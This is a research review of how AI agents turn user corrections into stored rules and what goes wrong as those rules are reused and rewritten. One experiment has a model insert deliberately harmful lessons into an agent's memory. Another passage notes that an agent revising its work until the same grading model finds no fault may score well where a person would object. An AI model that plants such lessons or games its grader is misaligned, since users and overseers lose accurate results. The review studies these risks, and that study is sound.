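In travel planning, the written rules account for most of the improvement, and checking adds at most three points. In ClawArena, checking improves results by another 15 or 16 points for every model. Agents using TellOnce completed the tasks about as well as the others, scoring at most 1.6 points below the best alternative.

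Checking also gives an agent extra chances to revise its work, with comments on what is wrong. Agents that received the rules as text got neither, and the researchers didn't equalise computation. A fairer comparison would also tell those agents to reread their rules and revise up to three times. If they then did as well as full TellOnce, the benefit would come from the extra attempts, and the compiled checks would be unnecessary.

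Another concern is that the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, ran the checks and scored the final responses. The scoring calls didn't include the stored rules or the check results. Still, an agent that revises its work until GPT-6 Luna finds no violation is likely to score well when GPT-6 Luna grades the final response, even where a person would object.

The researchers compared the simulated corrections with real ones, using 790 moments from five AI researchers' work. The simulator was good at predicting when a person would object (F1 of 0.91), but when it had to correct something, it expressed the same preference as the person only 67% of the time. The researchers also froze the memory in the main tests, so the results don't show what happens as a user keeps correcting the agent. Fixing one failure changes which failures appear next, so *SynAct* (2026) collects new feedback after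 every update.

Zhou and colleagues also tested feedback about how to complete coding tasks, rather than about personal preferences. After learning from 60 tasks, agents scored slightly higher on their first attempts at 49 new ones (38.2 against 36.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 38.6 against 37.0 for Sol). After further conversation with a simulated user, the gain grew to 5.4 points for Sol but shrank to 0.6 for Luna.

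### Editing what a model has inferred

If a model misreads a user's correction and the user never sees the resulting rule, the mistake can affect their work for months. *From Weights to Words* describes a way for people to see and change what a model has inferred from their choices.

The method starts by finding about ten qualities that matter in a domain. For films, these include emotional depth and humour. A language model proposes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into named qualities. It also compares options on each quality, and the researchers use these comparisons to find a direction in the embeddings that corresponds to, say, more humour. The method then represents a person's preferences as a list of weights, one for each quality.

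After each choice, the person sees three inferences, for example that they like films with emotional depth. In one version they keep or remove each inference. In the other they can move it along a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them. The model then finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{choices}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

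The first term measures how badly the weights predict the person's choices, and the second keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The third pulls them toward $\bar{\theta}$, the weights implied by the person's edits. The edits have no effect if $\mu$ is zero, and they override the choices if $\mu$ is very large.

The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Without any edits, the named qualities predicted choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows what the edits added.

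| Type of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, as is usual for an assistant with a new user. With more choices, the model without edits performed as well as the one with them.

Participants preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where keeping or removing inferences about films didn't improve the predictions. They may have preferred them simply because they had helped to write them. The comparison between preference and accuracy isn't exact, because the researchers calculated accuracy with settings chosen afterwards, while participants saw summaries made with the original settings. Still, a user's approval of a stored profile is weak evidence that it will predict what they want. Participants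 also couldn't add reasons of their own, such as avoiding a film because of its lead actor.

### What users of current assistants can change

Commercial assistants now offer simpler forms of this control. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026), users can see what Claude remembers by topic and edit or delete any of it. Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user turns this on. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) describes a separate memory for each project, a basic form of scope that would keep the rule about workaround comments out of the user's other projects.

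According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's saved memories remain until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates its selection of useful details. A correction meant to last therefore belongs in saved memories. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete a memory saved from it. If a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the details drawn from them for deletion within 30 days but doesn't delete the chats themselves.

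ChatGPT also shows users a summary of what it remembers. OpenAI warns that this summary may not include everything, according to AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a third-party guide. ChatGPT could therefore be using a mistaken preference that doesn't appear in the summary.

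## How does a system recognise a term it does not know?

TellOnce leaves a correction inactive when its meaning is ambiguous, but the system first has to detect the ambiguity. Suppose one of the shop's reviewers writes "Keep refund answers clean." Most readers would take "clean" to mean tidy or free of swearing, but the reviewers use it to mean "without disclaimers", such as a warning that processing times may vary. A system could store the rule, apply it to every refund question and never remove a disclaimer.

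Some unfamiliar words are inventions, such as "glooben" in the HelpSteer2 example. Software can find these easily because no dictionary lists them. Specialist terms, such as "hydromyelia", a condition of the spinal cord, appear in dictionaries but are rare outside their field. "Clean" is a familiar word with a local meaning, which is the sense a particular document, community or person gives a word and may differ from its usual sense. Software cannot detect a local meaning like this from the word's spelling or rarity. "Grandstand" is rare enough to stand out, but the reviewer may also be using it in a private sense.

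### Words that stand out by frequency

Software for automatic term extraction reads a collection of texts and lists the terms of their field. *Determining the Unithood of Word Sequences using Mutual Information and Independence Measure* (2008) divides this job into judging unithood, which is whether a sequence of words forms a stable unit, and termhood, which is how closely that unit relates to the concepts of the field.

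Software can judge unithood by checking whether words occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose the shop has 200,000 words of comments, in which "gift" occurs 400 times and "card" 500 times. If the words were in random order, "gift card" would occur about once. If it occurs 380 times instead, it is almost certainly a unit.

For termhood, a common approach is to compare the texts with general writing. One such measure is called weirdness, which *SemRe-Rank* (2017) credits to work by Ahmad and colleagues in 1999. *ATR4S* (2016) gives the formula:

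$$\text{weirdness}(t) = \frac{f_{\text{field}}(t)\,/\,N_{\text{field}}}{f_{\text{general}}(t)\,/\,N_{\text{general}}}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the term $t$ occurs in a collection and $N$ is the collection's total number of words. These invented figures compare the shop's comments with 100 million words of general text:

| Word | In the comments | In general text | Weirdness |
|---|---|---|---|
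| refund | 1,000 (5,000 per million) | 500 (5 per million) | 1,000 |
| grandstand | 30 (150 per million) | 50 (0.5 per million) | 300 |
| clean | 24 (120 per million) | 8,000 (80 per million) | 1.5 |

If the shop checks every word that scores above 20, it will find "grandstand" but miss "clean". Collecting more comments won't help, because the reviewers use "clean" about as often as everyone else, but with a different meaning. Weirdness measures how typical a word is of the shop's comments, so a word can score high even if its meaning is clear, as with "refund", which has the top score.

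Software could also compare the words around "clean" in the two collections. "Clean" might appear near "warning" and "caveat" in the comments, and near "kitchen" in general text. Linguists use this approach to detect changes in meaning, but 24 uses are little data for it.

### How well software finds terms

Even terms that stand out are hard to extract reliably. *ATE-IT at EVALITA 2026* (Cirillo, Di Nunzio and Vezzani, 2026) describes a competition in which nine teams tried to find waste-management terms in Italian municipal documents. The best system, built on a small language model trained for the task, reached an F1 of 61.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions but no examples, reached 52.6. The organisers kept some inconsistencies in the training data to make it realistic, so some errors may reflect uncertainty about what counts as a term.

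Part of the difficulty is deciding where a term ends. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automatic Term Extraction with Large Language Models via Syntactic Retrieval*, give the example of a sentence about a "blood pressure measurement", where an annotator might mark all three words or only the first two. They helped models by showing them example sentences with a similar grammatical structure, even from another field. A sentence about a "rotor speed reading" with only "rotor speed" marked would suggest marking only "blood pressure".

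When the examples came from other fields, Chun and colleagues' best language model did about as well as the best model trained for the task (F1 of 60.2 against 61.2). When training and test texts came from the same field, the trained model scored much higher on one collection (88.5 against 53.8). The language models in that study were small and are now old, but training examples still matter in newer work. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), the best model without training examples scored 33.7 at finding medical expressions. Two older, smaller models trained for the task scored about 84, and most of the newer models scored 88 or more once fine-tuned.

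*MedicalBench* (2026) tests whether a model can judge if a medical note documents a given concept, which may be only implied. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did best, with an F1 of 62, and the strongest models matched or beat a small model trained for the task. A shop with no labelled examples could therefore start with a strong language model, but it should expect missed terms and false alarms.

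### Familiar words with a local meaning

The best evidence on words like "clean" comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026). One of its examples is a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a rival uses a similar name that isn't listed, the distributor has no duty to report it. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when given only the reporting clause, but right when also given the definition.

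Nothing in the reporting clause suggests that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning, because the contract's drafters assumed that readers would know the definition. Reviewers who work together make the same assumption about "clean".

Wu and Xiao wrote definitions for an imaginary trading desk and an imaginary restaurant group, so they knew exactly which words had a special meaning. A model then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, each testing a consequence of a definition. They took further questions from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange.

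The first test measured whether models could follow a definition they were given, using 1,244 questions written by people. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. The GPT models can therefore usually apply a definition, and their main problem is not having one.

The next table gives the results for 456 questions about the imaginary businesses, which the models answered without definitions. The last two columns show how well two warning signs identified DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors: disagreement among ten answers to the same question, and low stated confidence. Both columns give AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

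| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash errors | GPT-6 Astra errors | Disagreement (AUC) | Low confidence (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 44% | 37% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Word in its usual sense | 15% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both models made the most errors on redefined common words, although the invented words were rarer. The models seem to fall back on a redefined word's usual meaning, which an invented word doesn't have. Their stated confidence gives some warning about invented words but is no better than chance on redefined ones.

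Asking again doesn't help much either. On a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 229 incorrectly. When asked ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time for 93 of them (41%). Taking the majority of the ten answers still left 142 of the 229 wrong. A second model may not help, because models tend to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

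A more direct approach is to ask a model whether a word has a special use in a collection. This worked almost perfectly for the imaginary businesses, where the AUC for telling redefined words from ordinary ones was 0.98. On the real texts, the model's judgments barely predicted which words needed a definition. Supplying the community's definition corrected 29% of the answers about Reddit terms that the model had labelled as having a special meaning, and 27% of the answers about terms it had labelled as having none. The redefinitions Wu and Xiao designed were probably more obvious than those in real communities.

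### What a definition repairs

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% of the 761 questions correctly without a definition and 97% with the original one. It scored 95% with a paraphrase that a model wrote from the source material, but 71% when it wrote its own definition without that material. Compared with having no definition, using its own corrected 86 answers and made 79 correct ones wrong. A shop that lets its chatbot define "clean" itself could therefore expect almost no benefit.

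Some of the gain from the original definitions could have come from matching words, since the right answer often shared vocabulary with the definition. Wu and Xiao checked this using 180 questions for which a simple test found no such clue. Accuracy was 62% without a definition, 91% with the original and 54% with the model's own guess at one, so the original definitions still helped a lot.

Real contracts were harder. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 questions about them, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 84% when it was given the contracts' definitions. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. (The sample overrepresents difficult questions. Across all 6,529 questions they scored, Wu and Xiao estimate that the error rate without definitions is 13% rather than 21%.) A contract's definition may refer to other parts of the document, and in one case the answer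 depended on an exhibit that had been blacked out. In a separate set of 671 questions written around the definitions, providing their original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. A definition evidently helps most when the answer depends only on that definition.

The answer keys are a weakness, because models drafted them. When two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both supported the stored answer for 18 questions about the imaginary businesses and 13 about contracts, but only 5 about the cryptocurrency exchange and 3 about Reddit. One researcher then reviewed 27 questions, most of which the models had disagreed about, and judged 14 to be faulty or unsupported by the source. Some of the remaining contract errors may therefore be errors in the key. The results for the imaginary businesses are more trustworthy, but those businesses' vocabulary was designed to cause misreadings.

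It is also unclear how often missing definitions matter in ordinary work. On two public tests of contract reading, adding definitions changed the scores by at most 1.1 points.

All of these texts were documents rather than annotators' explanations, so the shop's problem is probably harder. A contract usually defines its terms somewhere, although Wu and Xiao's search software included the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages it retrieved. The reviewers may never have written down what they mean by "clean". But the shop can ask them, which the models in the experiments couldn't do.

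### Tests of jargon and new words

A model may be able to explain a term without recognising that it needs explaining. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested both abilities on medical records with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model chose the right definition from five options 76.1% of the time. It correctly judged whether a term in a sentence was jargon 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its mistakes included everyday words with clinical senses. "Tears", for example, can mean ruptures in a muscle in a medical record.

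A version of the model fine-tuned on medical text did worse on both tests, scoring 74.1% and 53.1%. It was also overconfident and tended to label everything in a medical record as jargon, including "tablet" and "addiction". Of the 368 jargon questions it got wrong but the general model got right, 367 were false alarms. Training a model on a shop's own texts might therefore make it worse at noticing which words outsiders won't understand.

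Some of those false alarms may be defensible. The ordinary words in the test came from a list of terms that experts thought people with no more than a seventh-grade education would find difficult. Keng and Sun used software to compare each term's medical definition with an everyday one, and reclassified the term as ordinary if the two were close enough. But they had told the models that jargon means words a layperson is unlikely to understand, and by that definition the experts might have agreed with the medical model that some of these terms were jargon.

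New words are easier to study, because researchers can tell whether a word appeared before or after a model's training data ends. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions. One is "gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence and is made from one syllable of each of three words. The researchers asked 21 models to define the words and expressions. The table shows the average share that the 13 commercial models defined correctly.

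| What the model saw | Words from before its training cutoff | Words from after it |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| The word in one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |

One sentence of context nearly tripled the share of the newest words that models could define, but they still failed to define more than two-thirds correctly. They did much better at choosing which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, getting 83.3% right for the newest words. A model can therefore use a word plausibly without being able to define it, so a fluent response that contains "grandstand" doesn't prove that the model knows what the reviewer meant. Another model marked the definitions, and its marks agreed with a person's 81% of the time.

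Kim and colleagues' method of finding new words is also useful. Their software looks for words missing from dictionaries, common patterns of word formation, and phrases that introduce an unfamiliar expression, such as "the neologism X". It then removes words already in use at the time and has a language model examine dated examples of the rest. Only 19% of the 2,000 top-ranked candidates were new words, but a human annotator accepted 95.5% of a sample that had passed the checks. The method would find a new word such as "gapbunssa", but it deliberately leaves out old words with new senses, such as "clean", because it is hard to say when a new sense became established.

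### Teaching a model a new word

Some concepts are easier to recognise than to define. A reviewer might point to 50 responses that grandstand but still struggle to say what they have in common. Neologism learning uses such examples to add a new word to a model's vocabulary.

A language model processes each word, or part of a word, as an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add one new embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The training data resembles preference pairs. Each example has a question followed by an instruction such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word. It also has a response $y^+$ that shows the concept and a response $y^-$ that doesn't. Training then changes only the numbers in the new embedding, to reduce

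$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+)\big)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a fixed number that controls the strength of the effect. The first term falls as the new word favours the response with the concept over the one without it. The second falls as the response with the concept becomes more likely in its own right, so training can't succeed merely by making the other response less likely. (This is the version of the formula in a later study by Park and colleagues, who follow the same method.)

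Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for each of seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, a small model, using 2,100 examples per concept. They measured how much of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples each word closed. For example, the model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so answers averaging two sentences would close 98% of the gap. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, with at least 95% for six of the concepts and 36% for the seventh, longer answers.

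The model could also describe some of its new words. For a word that stood for deliberately wrong answers, it wrote that such answers showed a complete lack of understanding of the question. Hewitt and colleagues used a second model to combine the answers to 12 questions about each word into one description. They then put that description in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the original model behaved the same way. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word that made the model say "like" more often.

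Descriptions can also pass this test and still make no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 sentences to four. A shop that tested only a definition's effect on the chatbot could end up with one that no reviewer would recognise, so a person should read it too.

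It isn't clear that a trained word works better than an ordinary instruction. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared the two on another small model. For answers under 50 words, the trained word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the trained word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Both trained words were weaker when used together in one prompt, especially the one for children, which closed only 23.4%.

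Trained words may be more useful for concepts that nobody can put into an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with answers that a stronger model would find more probable. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples did better (92% against 74%).

Models wrote the training examples in both studies, so neither shows that a trained word can capture what a person means. The shop could try training a word on responses that reviewers had marked as grandstanding. This would take hundreds of responses and access to the model's embeddings, so for most words it is easier to ask the reviewer.

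### A procedure for defining terms

These results suggest a procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The shop starts by flagging words that may need a definition. Weirdness scores and dictionary checks will find "grandstand" and any invented words, and searching for phrases such as "what we call" will find a few more. Neither these methods nor the model's confidence will find "clean", so the shop should also flag the words that express the judgment in each rule it is about to store. The only such word in "Keep refund answers clean" is "clean".

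The shop can then check each flagged word against how reviewers have used it. Suppose they have described 20 responses as clean and 20 as not clean. A model that isn't shown their labels sorts the same 40 responses by the word's usual meaning. If it matches their labels on only 22, the reviewers probably mean something else by the word. Unlike the model's confidence, this test uses information from people. It can miss a local meaning that gives the same labels as the usual one on those 40 responses, so it helps to include some whose only fault is a disclaimer.

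Next, the shop should look for a definition in its style guide and training documents, then ask the reviewer who used the word. People may find it hard to define a word they use without thinking, so the reviewer should also supply a response that fits the word and one that nearly does. A second reviewer should answer separately, because "clean" may be one person's habit rather than the team's. A model can tidy up the wording, but the shop should keep the original. On the Reddit questions, the communities' own definitions raised accuracy from 66% to 93%, while a model's paraphrases raised it only to 79%. That comparison somewhat favours the original definitions, because the model that wrote the questions had seen them.

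The definition then goes into the rule store with its source and scope. Terminologists call such a record a term entry, and it describes one concept rather than one word. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Building from Scratch*, show why this matters in their work on a database of legal terms. Chinese and Japanese share a pair of characters that means "patent" in Japanese law but "special authorisation" in Chinese law. A database with one entry per spelling would mix them up. The shop's entry for "clean" might look like this:

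| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Contains no disclaimers |
| Reviewer's words | "No 'times may vary' stuff" |
| Source | Two refund reviewers, asked separately |
| Applies to | Reviewers' comments on refund answers |
| Doesn't apply to | Customers' messages, product care instructions |
| Fits | "Your refund will arrive on 4 May." |
| Doesn't fit | "Your refund should arrive on 4 May, but processing times may vary." |

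Finally, the shop tests the entry on comments and responses that were not used to write it. The model sorts them with and without the definition, and the shop counts the mistakes the definition corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong. The test should include ordinary uses of the term, such as a customer asking how to clean a coffee machine, and responses near the edge of the definition. If a response gives the refund date and adds that refunds to gift cards take longer, the model may count the added remark as a disclaimer and reject the response. The reviewer wanted customers to know about the exception, so the entry needs another line saying that a fact about the customer's own refund is not a disclaimer.

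## What goes wrong when extracted rules are reused and rewritten many times?

The shop's entry for "clean" needed an extra line as soon as anyone tested it, and more corrections will follow. The rule store might receive hundreds over a year, with a language model occasionally tidying the text. The store can get worse even if each edit is sensible. A rewrite may drop a detail, such as the line that protects the remark about gift cards. A wrong rule may also come back after the shop deletes it, because a model extracts new rules from the chatbot's past answers, which followed that rule.

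In nearly all the experiments on these problems, agents extract rules from records of their own work rather than from human explanations.

### Losing detail in one rewrite

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of context collapse, a sudden loss of detail when a model rewrites its accumulated advice in full. The agent worked on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and music. It used an existing memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model repeatedly rewrites all the advice. At step 60 the advice ran to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no advice at all.

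A model that has to rewrite a long text tends to shorten it, dropping specific advice first. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic prompt-writing repeatedly produced near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The shop's equivalent would be "give clear and helpful refund answers". No reviewer would dispute that rule, but it would give the chatbot no guidance on gift cards.

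The AppWorld case is a single run, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. *AnalogAgent* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual loss in circuit design, where agents that keep rewriting their notes drop technical details they still need.

Both teams stop the model from rewriting everything. Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, stores guidance as a list of separate items, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. After each task, one model call draws lessons from the attempt and another turns them into a few new items. Ordinary software then adds these to the list and uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates. A careless edit can therefore damage only a few items.

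The best evidence for this remedy comes from a test that ran ACE with and without itemised edits, using the same model and tasks. The agent averaged 53.3% on two AppWorld measures without guidance, 56.9% when a model rewrote the guidance in full, and 70.3% with itemised edits. Most of ACE's benefit on these tasks therefore depended on not rewriting the list in full. With itemised edits, the agent read more than twice as much text per task as it did without guidance, although caching reduces the computation needed to reread the same list.

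Itemised edits preserve mistakes just as they preserve good advice. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on FiNER, a task in which a model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 types. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without seeing correct answers, but rose to 76.7% when it could see them.

The researchers also had a model insert deliberately harmful lessons while ACE learned from FiNER's practice examples. ACE scored 76.1% with one harmful lesson in every five steps, compared with 78.3% with none. With a harmful lesson at every step, it scored 66.7%, below the model without guidance. Occasional harmful lessons did little damage, but a shop that consistently misreads "clean" is closer to the case with one at every step.

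### How a wrong rule comes back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term error reproduction for the return of a mistaken rule because new rules are extracted from behaviour that the old rule shaped. In the shop, it could happen like this:

1. A model misreads a reviewer's comment and stores the rule "Refund answers should contain only the date."
2. The chatbot follows the rule and stops mentioning the delay for gift cards.
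3. The shop saves these conversations. Most customers didn't pay by gift card and had no complaint, so the shop marks most of the conversations as successful.
4. Someone notices the mistake and deletes the rule.
5. Months later, a model looks for patterns in the successful conversations, finds that good answers contain only a date, and writes the rule again in different words.

The second version looks like fresh evidence for the first, although it comes from the same misreading.

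Wang and colleagues split the risk into three parts. Suppose the shop has some way of flagging bad rules. Each time a model extracts a new rule, the probability that it reads records made under a flagged rule, writes another flagged rule and gets that rule into the store is

$$P = q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the records include some made under a flagged rule, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new rule is also flagged if they do, and $\eta$ is the probability that the system then stores it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 6%. The shop could lower $q$ by leaving out affected records, $\alpha$ by extracting more carefully, or $\eta$ by checking rules before storing them. The formula covers one extraction and doesn't predict that errors will multiply.

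Wang and colleagues looked for this process in practice by recording which stored rules an agent had in its prompt during each attempt, so they could trace each new rule back to the older ones behind it. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings, they flagged new rules more often when at least one of the older rules behind them was also flagged. The largest gap was 55 points.

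This association could plausibly come from mistakes passing from one rule to the next, but nobody has shown that it does. If household tasks that involve heating food are hard, both earlier and later rules about heating will look harmful, even if no mistake passed between them. The paper also doesn't give the number of rules in each group, so the 55-point gap could come from very few rules.

### Discarding rules after use

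Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores records of past attempts and their results but doesn't keep rules. For each new task, the system retrieves the records of similar attempts. It can give these to the agent as they are, or have a model turn them into advice. The advice can describe actions that worked, set out an overall plan, or warn against past failures. The system deletes the advice after the agent has used it once.

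The system usually chooses among these four options by their results on up to ten similar tasks. It picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the option's average reward, $N$ is the number of similar tasks and $n$ is how many of them used that option. A success earns 1, minus 0.05 if it needed an extra model call to write advice. Suppose that warnings averaged 0.65 over two of the ten tasks and plans averaged 0.75 over four. Warnings score 1.19 and plans 1.13, so the system tries warnings, which it has tested less.

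The researchers compared this with other kinds of memory on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. They then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate over the three benchmarks for each model.

| What the agent kept | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B | All three |
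|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Rules | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Records | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Records, with rules discarded after use | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Stored rules were still better than no memory, by about eight points on average. But agents did better with records alone, and best when they wrote new advice for each task. Pruning didn't rescue the stored rules: AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes the rules with the worst results, averaged 46.7%. (It also differs in how it writes and retrieves rules, so this isn't a clean test of pruning.)

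Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both exceptions were with Gemma. On household tasks, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent keeps written reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0% to Anti-Persistence's 97.3%. On science tasks, keeping both records and rules scored 56.3% to Anti-Persistence's 54.1%. Both losses were narrow, but across all three benchmarks, discarding rules gained Gemma only 0.6 points over keeping both records and rules. Gemma also had the highest score of the three models when none had memory, so stored rules may do less harm to stronger models, though three models are too few to be sure.

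In a stricter comparison, the agents wrote advice in the same way and differed only in whether they saved it. Llama solved 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it saved it, slightly below its score with no memory. On shopping tasks, it solved 46.3% when it discarded its advice and 34.0% when it saved it. Qwen's scores fell less when it saved its advice, by 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping tasks. This test did not include Gemma.

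This shows that saved rules can hurt performance, but they could do so without reproducing any errors. A rule may turn up in a task it doesn't fit, as happened with Roy Choudhury and colleagues' rule about cancer drugs. Vetting the rules doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen each new rule, Qwen's success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% in the system that kept only rules, but adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

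Discarding rules also means losing the help that correct ones give. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules that GPT-5.5 had written for the test, and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, Qwen completed about five more tasks with the correct rules and about one fewer with the wrong ones. A system that discards all its rules has to work out good advice again each time, and Wang and colleagues accept that keeping some well-verified rules might be better.

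Records of failed attempts can also mislead a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models difficult problems with one or two failed attempts at each, and told them to check those attempts before answering. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition maths problems, a single failed attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong usually didn't restore their accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new answers were structurally closer to the failed attempt than answers written without it were.

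An attempt at a different task would probably mislead a model less. Anti-Persistence also takes plans and action patterns only from successful attempts, and turns failures into warnings. But the result is a reason not to put rejected responses in a chatbot's prompt as examples of what to avoid.

### Expert rules that apply only after a failure

*SynAct* reports much better results from rules that are kept and revised over many rounds. Its system sends selected decisions to an expert, who writes the rules, and the agent uses a rule only after failing.

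To choose the decisions, the system has the agent attempt each practice task eight times. It then looks for points where several attempts had reached the same situation, took different actions and ended differently. The score for such a point is the mutual information between action and ending:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,H(O \mid A=a)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if all the attempts end the same way and 1 if they split evenly between two endings. $N$ is the number of attempts compared, and $n_a$ is how many of them took action $a$.

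Suppose four of eight attempts at a refund query first check how the customer paid, and the other four don't. If the attempts that check all end in one answer and the rest all end in another, $H(O)$ is 1 and the entropy within each group is 0, so the decision scores 1. If both groups end in the same mixture of answers, the decision scores 0, because checking made no difference. The score doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the system can find important decisions even on tasks where all eight attempts fail.

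The expert, Claude Opus 4.6, receives the top decisions from all the tasks at once, with two diverging attempts for each and usually a note of which succeeded. It writes two to four lines of instructions and describes the mistake they should prevent. In a crafting game, the instructions included checking that every ingredient was in the inventory before crafting, and the mistake was trying to craft without the ingredients and then repeating the failed step. Because the expert was a model, the experiment doesn't test whether a person would write equally useful rules.

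When the agent gets a new task, it first tries without the rule. If it fails, the agent's model checks whether the failure matches the described mistake, and if so, the agent tries once more with the rule in its prompt. After each round, the agent repeats the practice tasks with the current rule, and the expert adds, keeps or removes lines based on the results.

*SynAct* tested four models on four kinds of task for ten rounds, for a total of 160 evaluations. Only one fell below its starting point, by 0.2 points. The average gain was 8.3 points after the first round and 8.5 after the tenth, so repeated revision didn't make the rules worse on average, but it didn't improve them much either.

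The count of 160 is less impressive than it sounds because the test design nearly guarantees it. If the agent solves a task on its first attempt, the task counts as solved and the agent never sees the rule. The rule is used only on a second attempt, so the most a useless rule can do is waste that attempt. A rule can get much worse without the score falling below its starting point. With Gemma 3 12B on shell commands, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 35.8% after the first round, then fell to 25.0% by the tenth. With only 40 tasks, that is a drop of about four tasks, but it removed nearly all of the first rule's benefit.

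### Outside correction, selective use or easier tasks?

*SynAct* found so few losses because its agents used the rules selectively. Applying the same rules to every database question turned 32 to 36 successes into failures, while applying them only after a matching failure turned none. ReasoningBank, a memory system that had help from the same outside expert but supplied its advice on every task, still lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on database questions from 47.6% to 30.0%.

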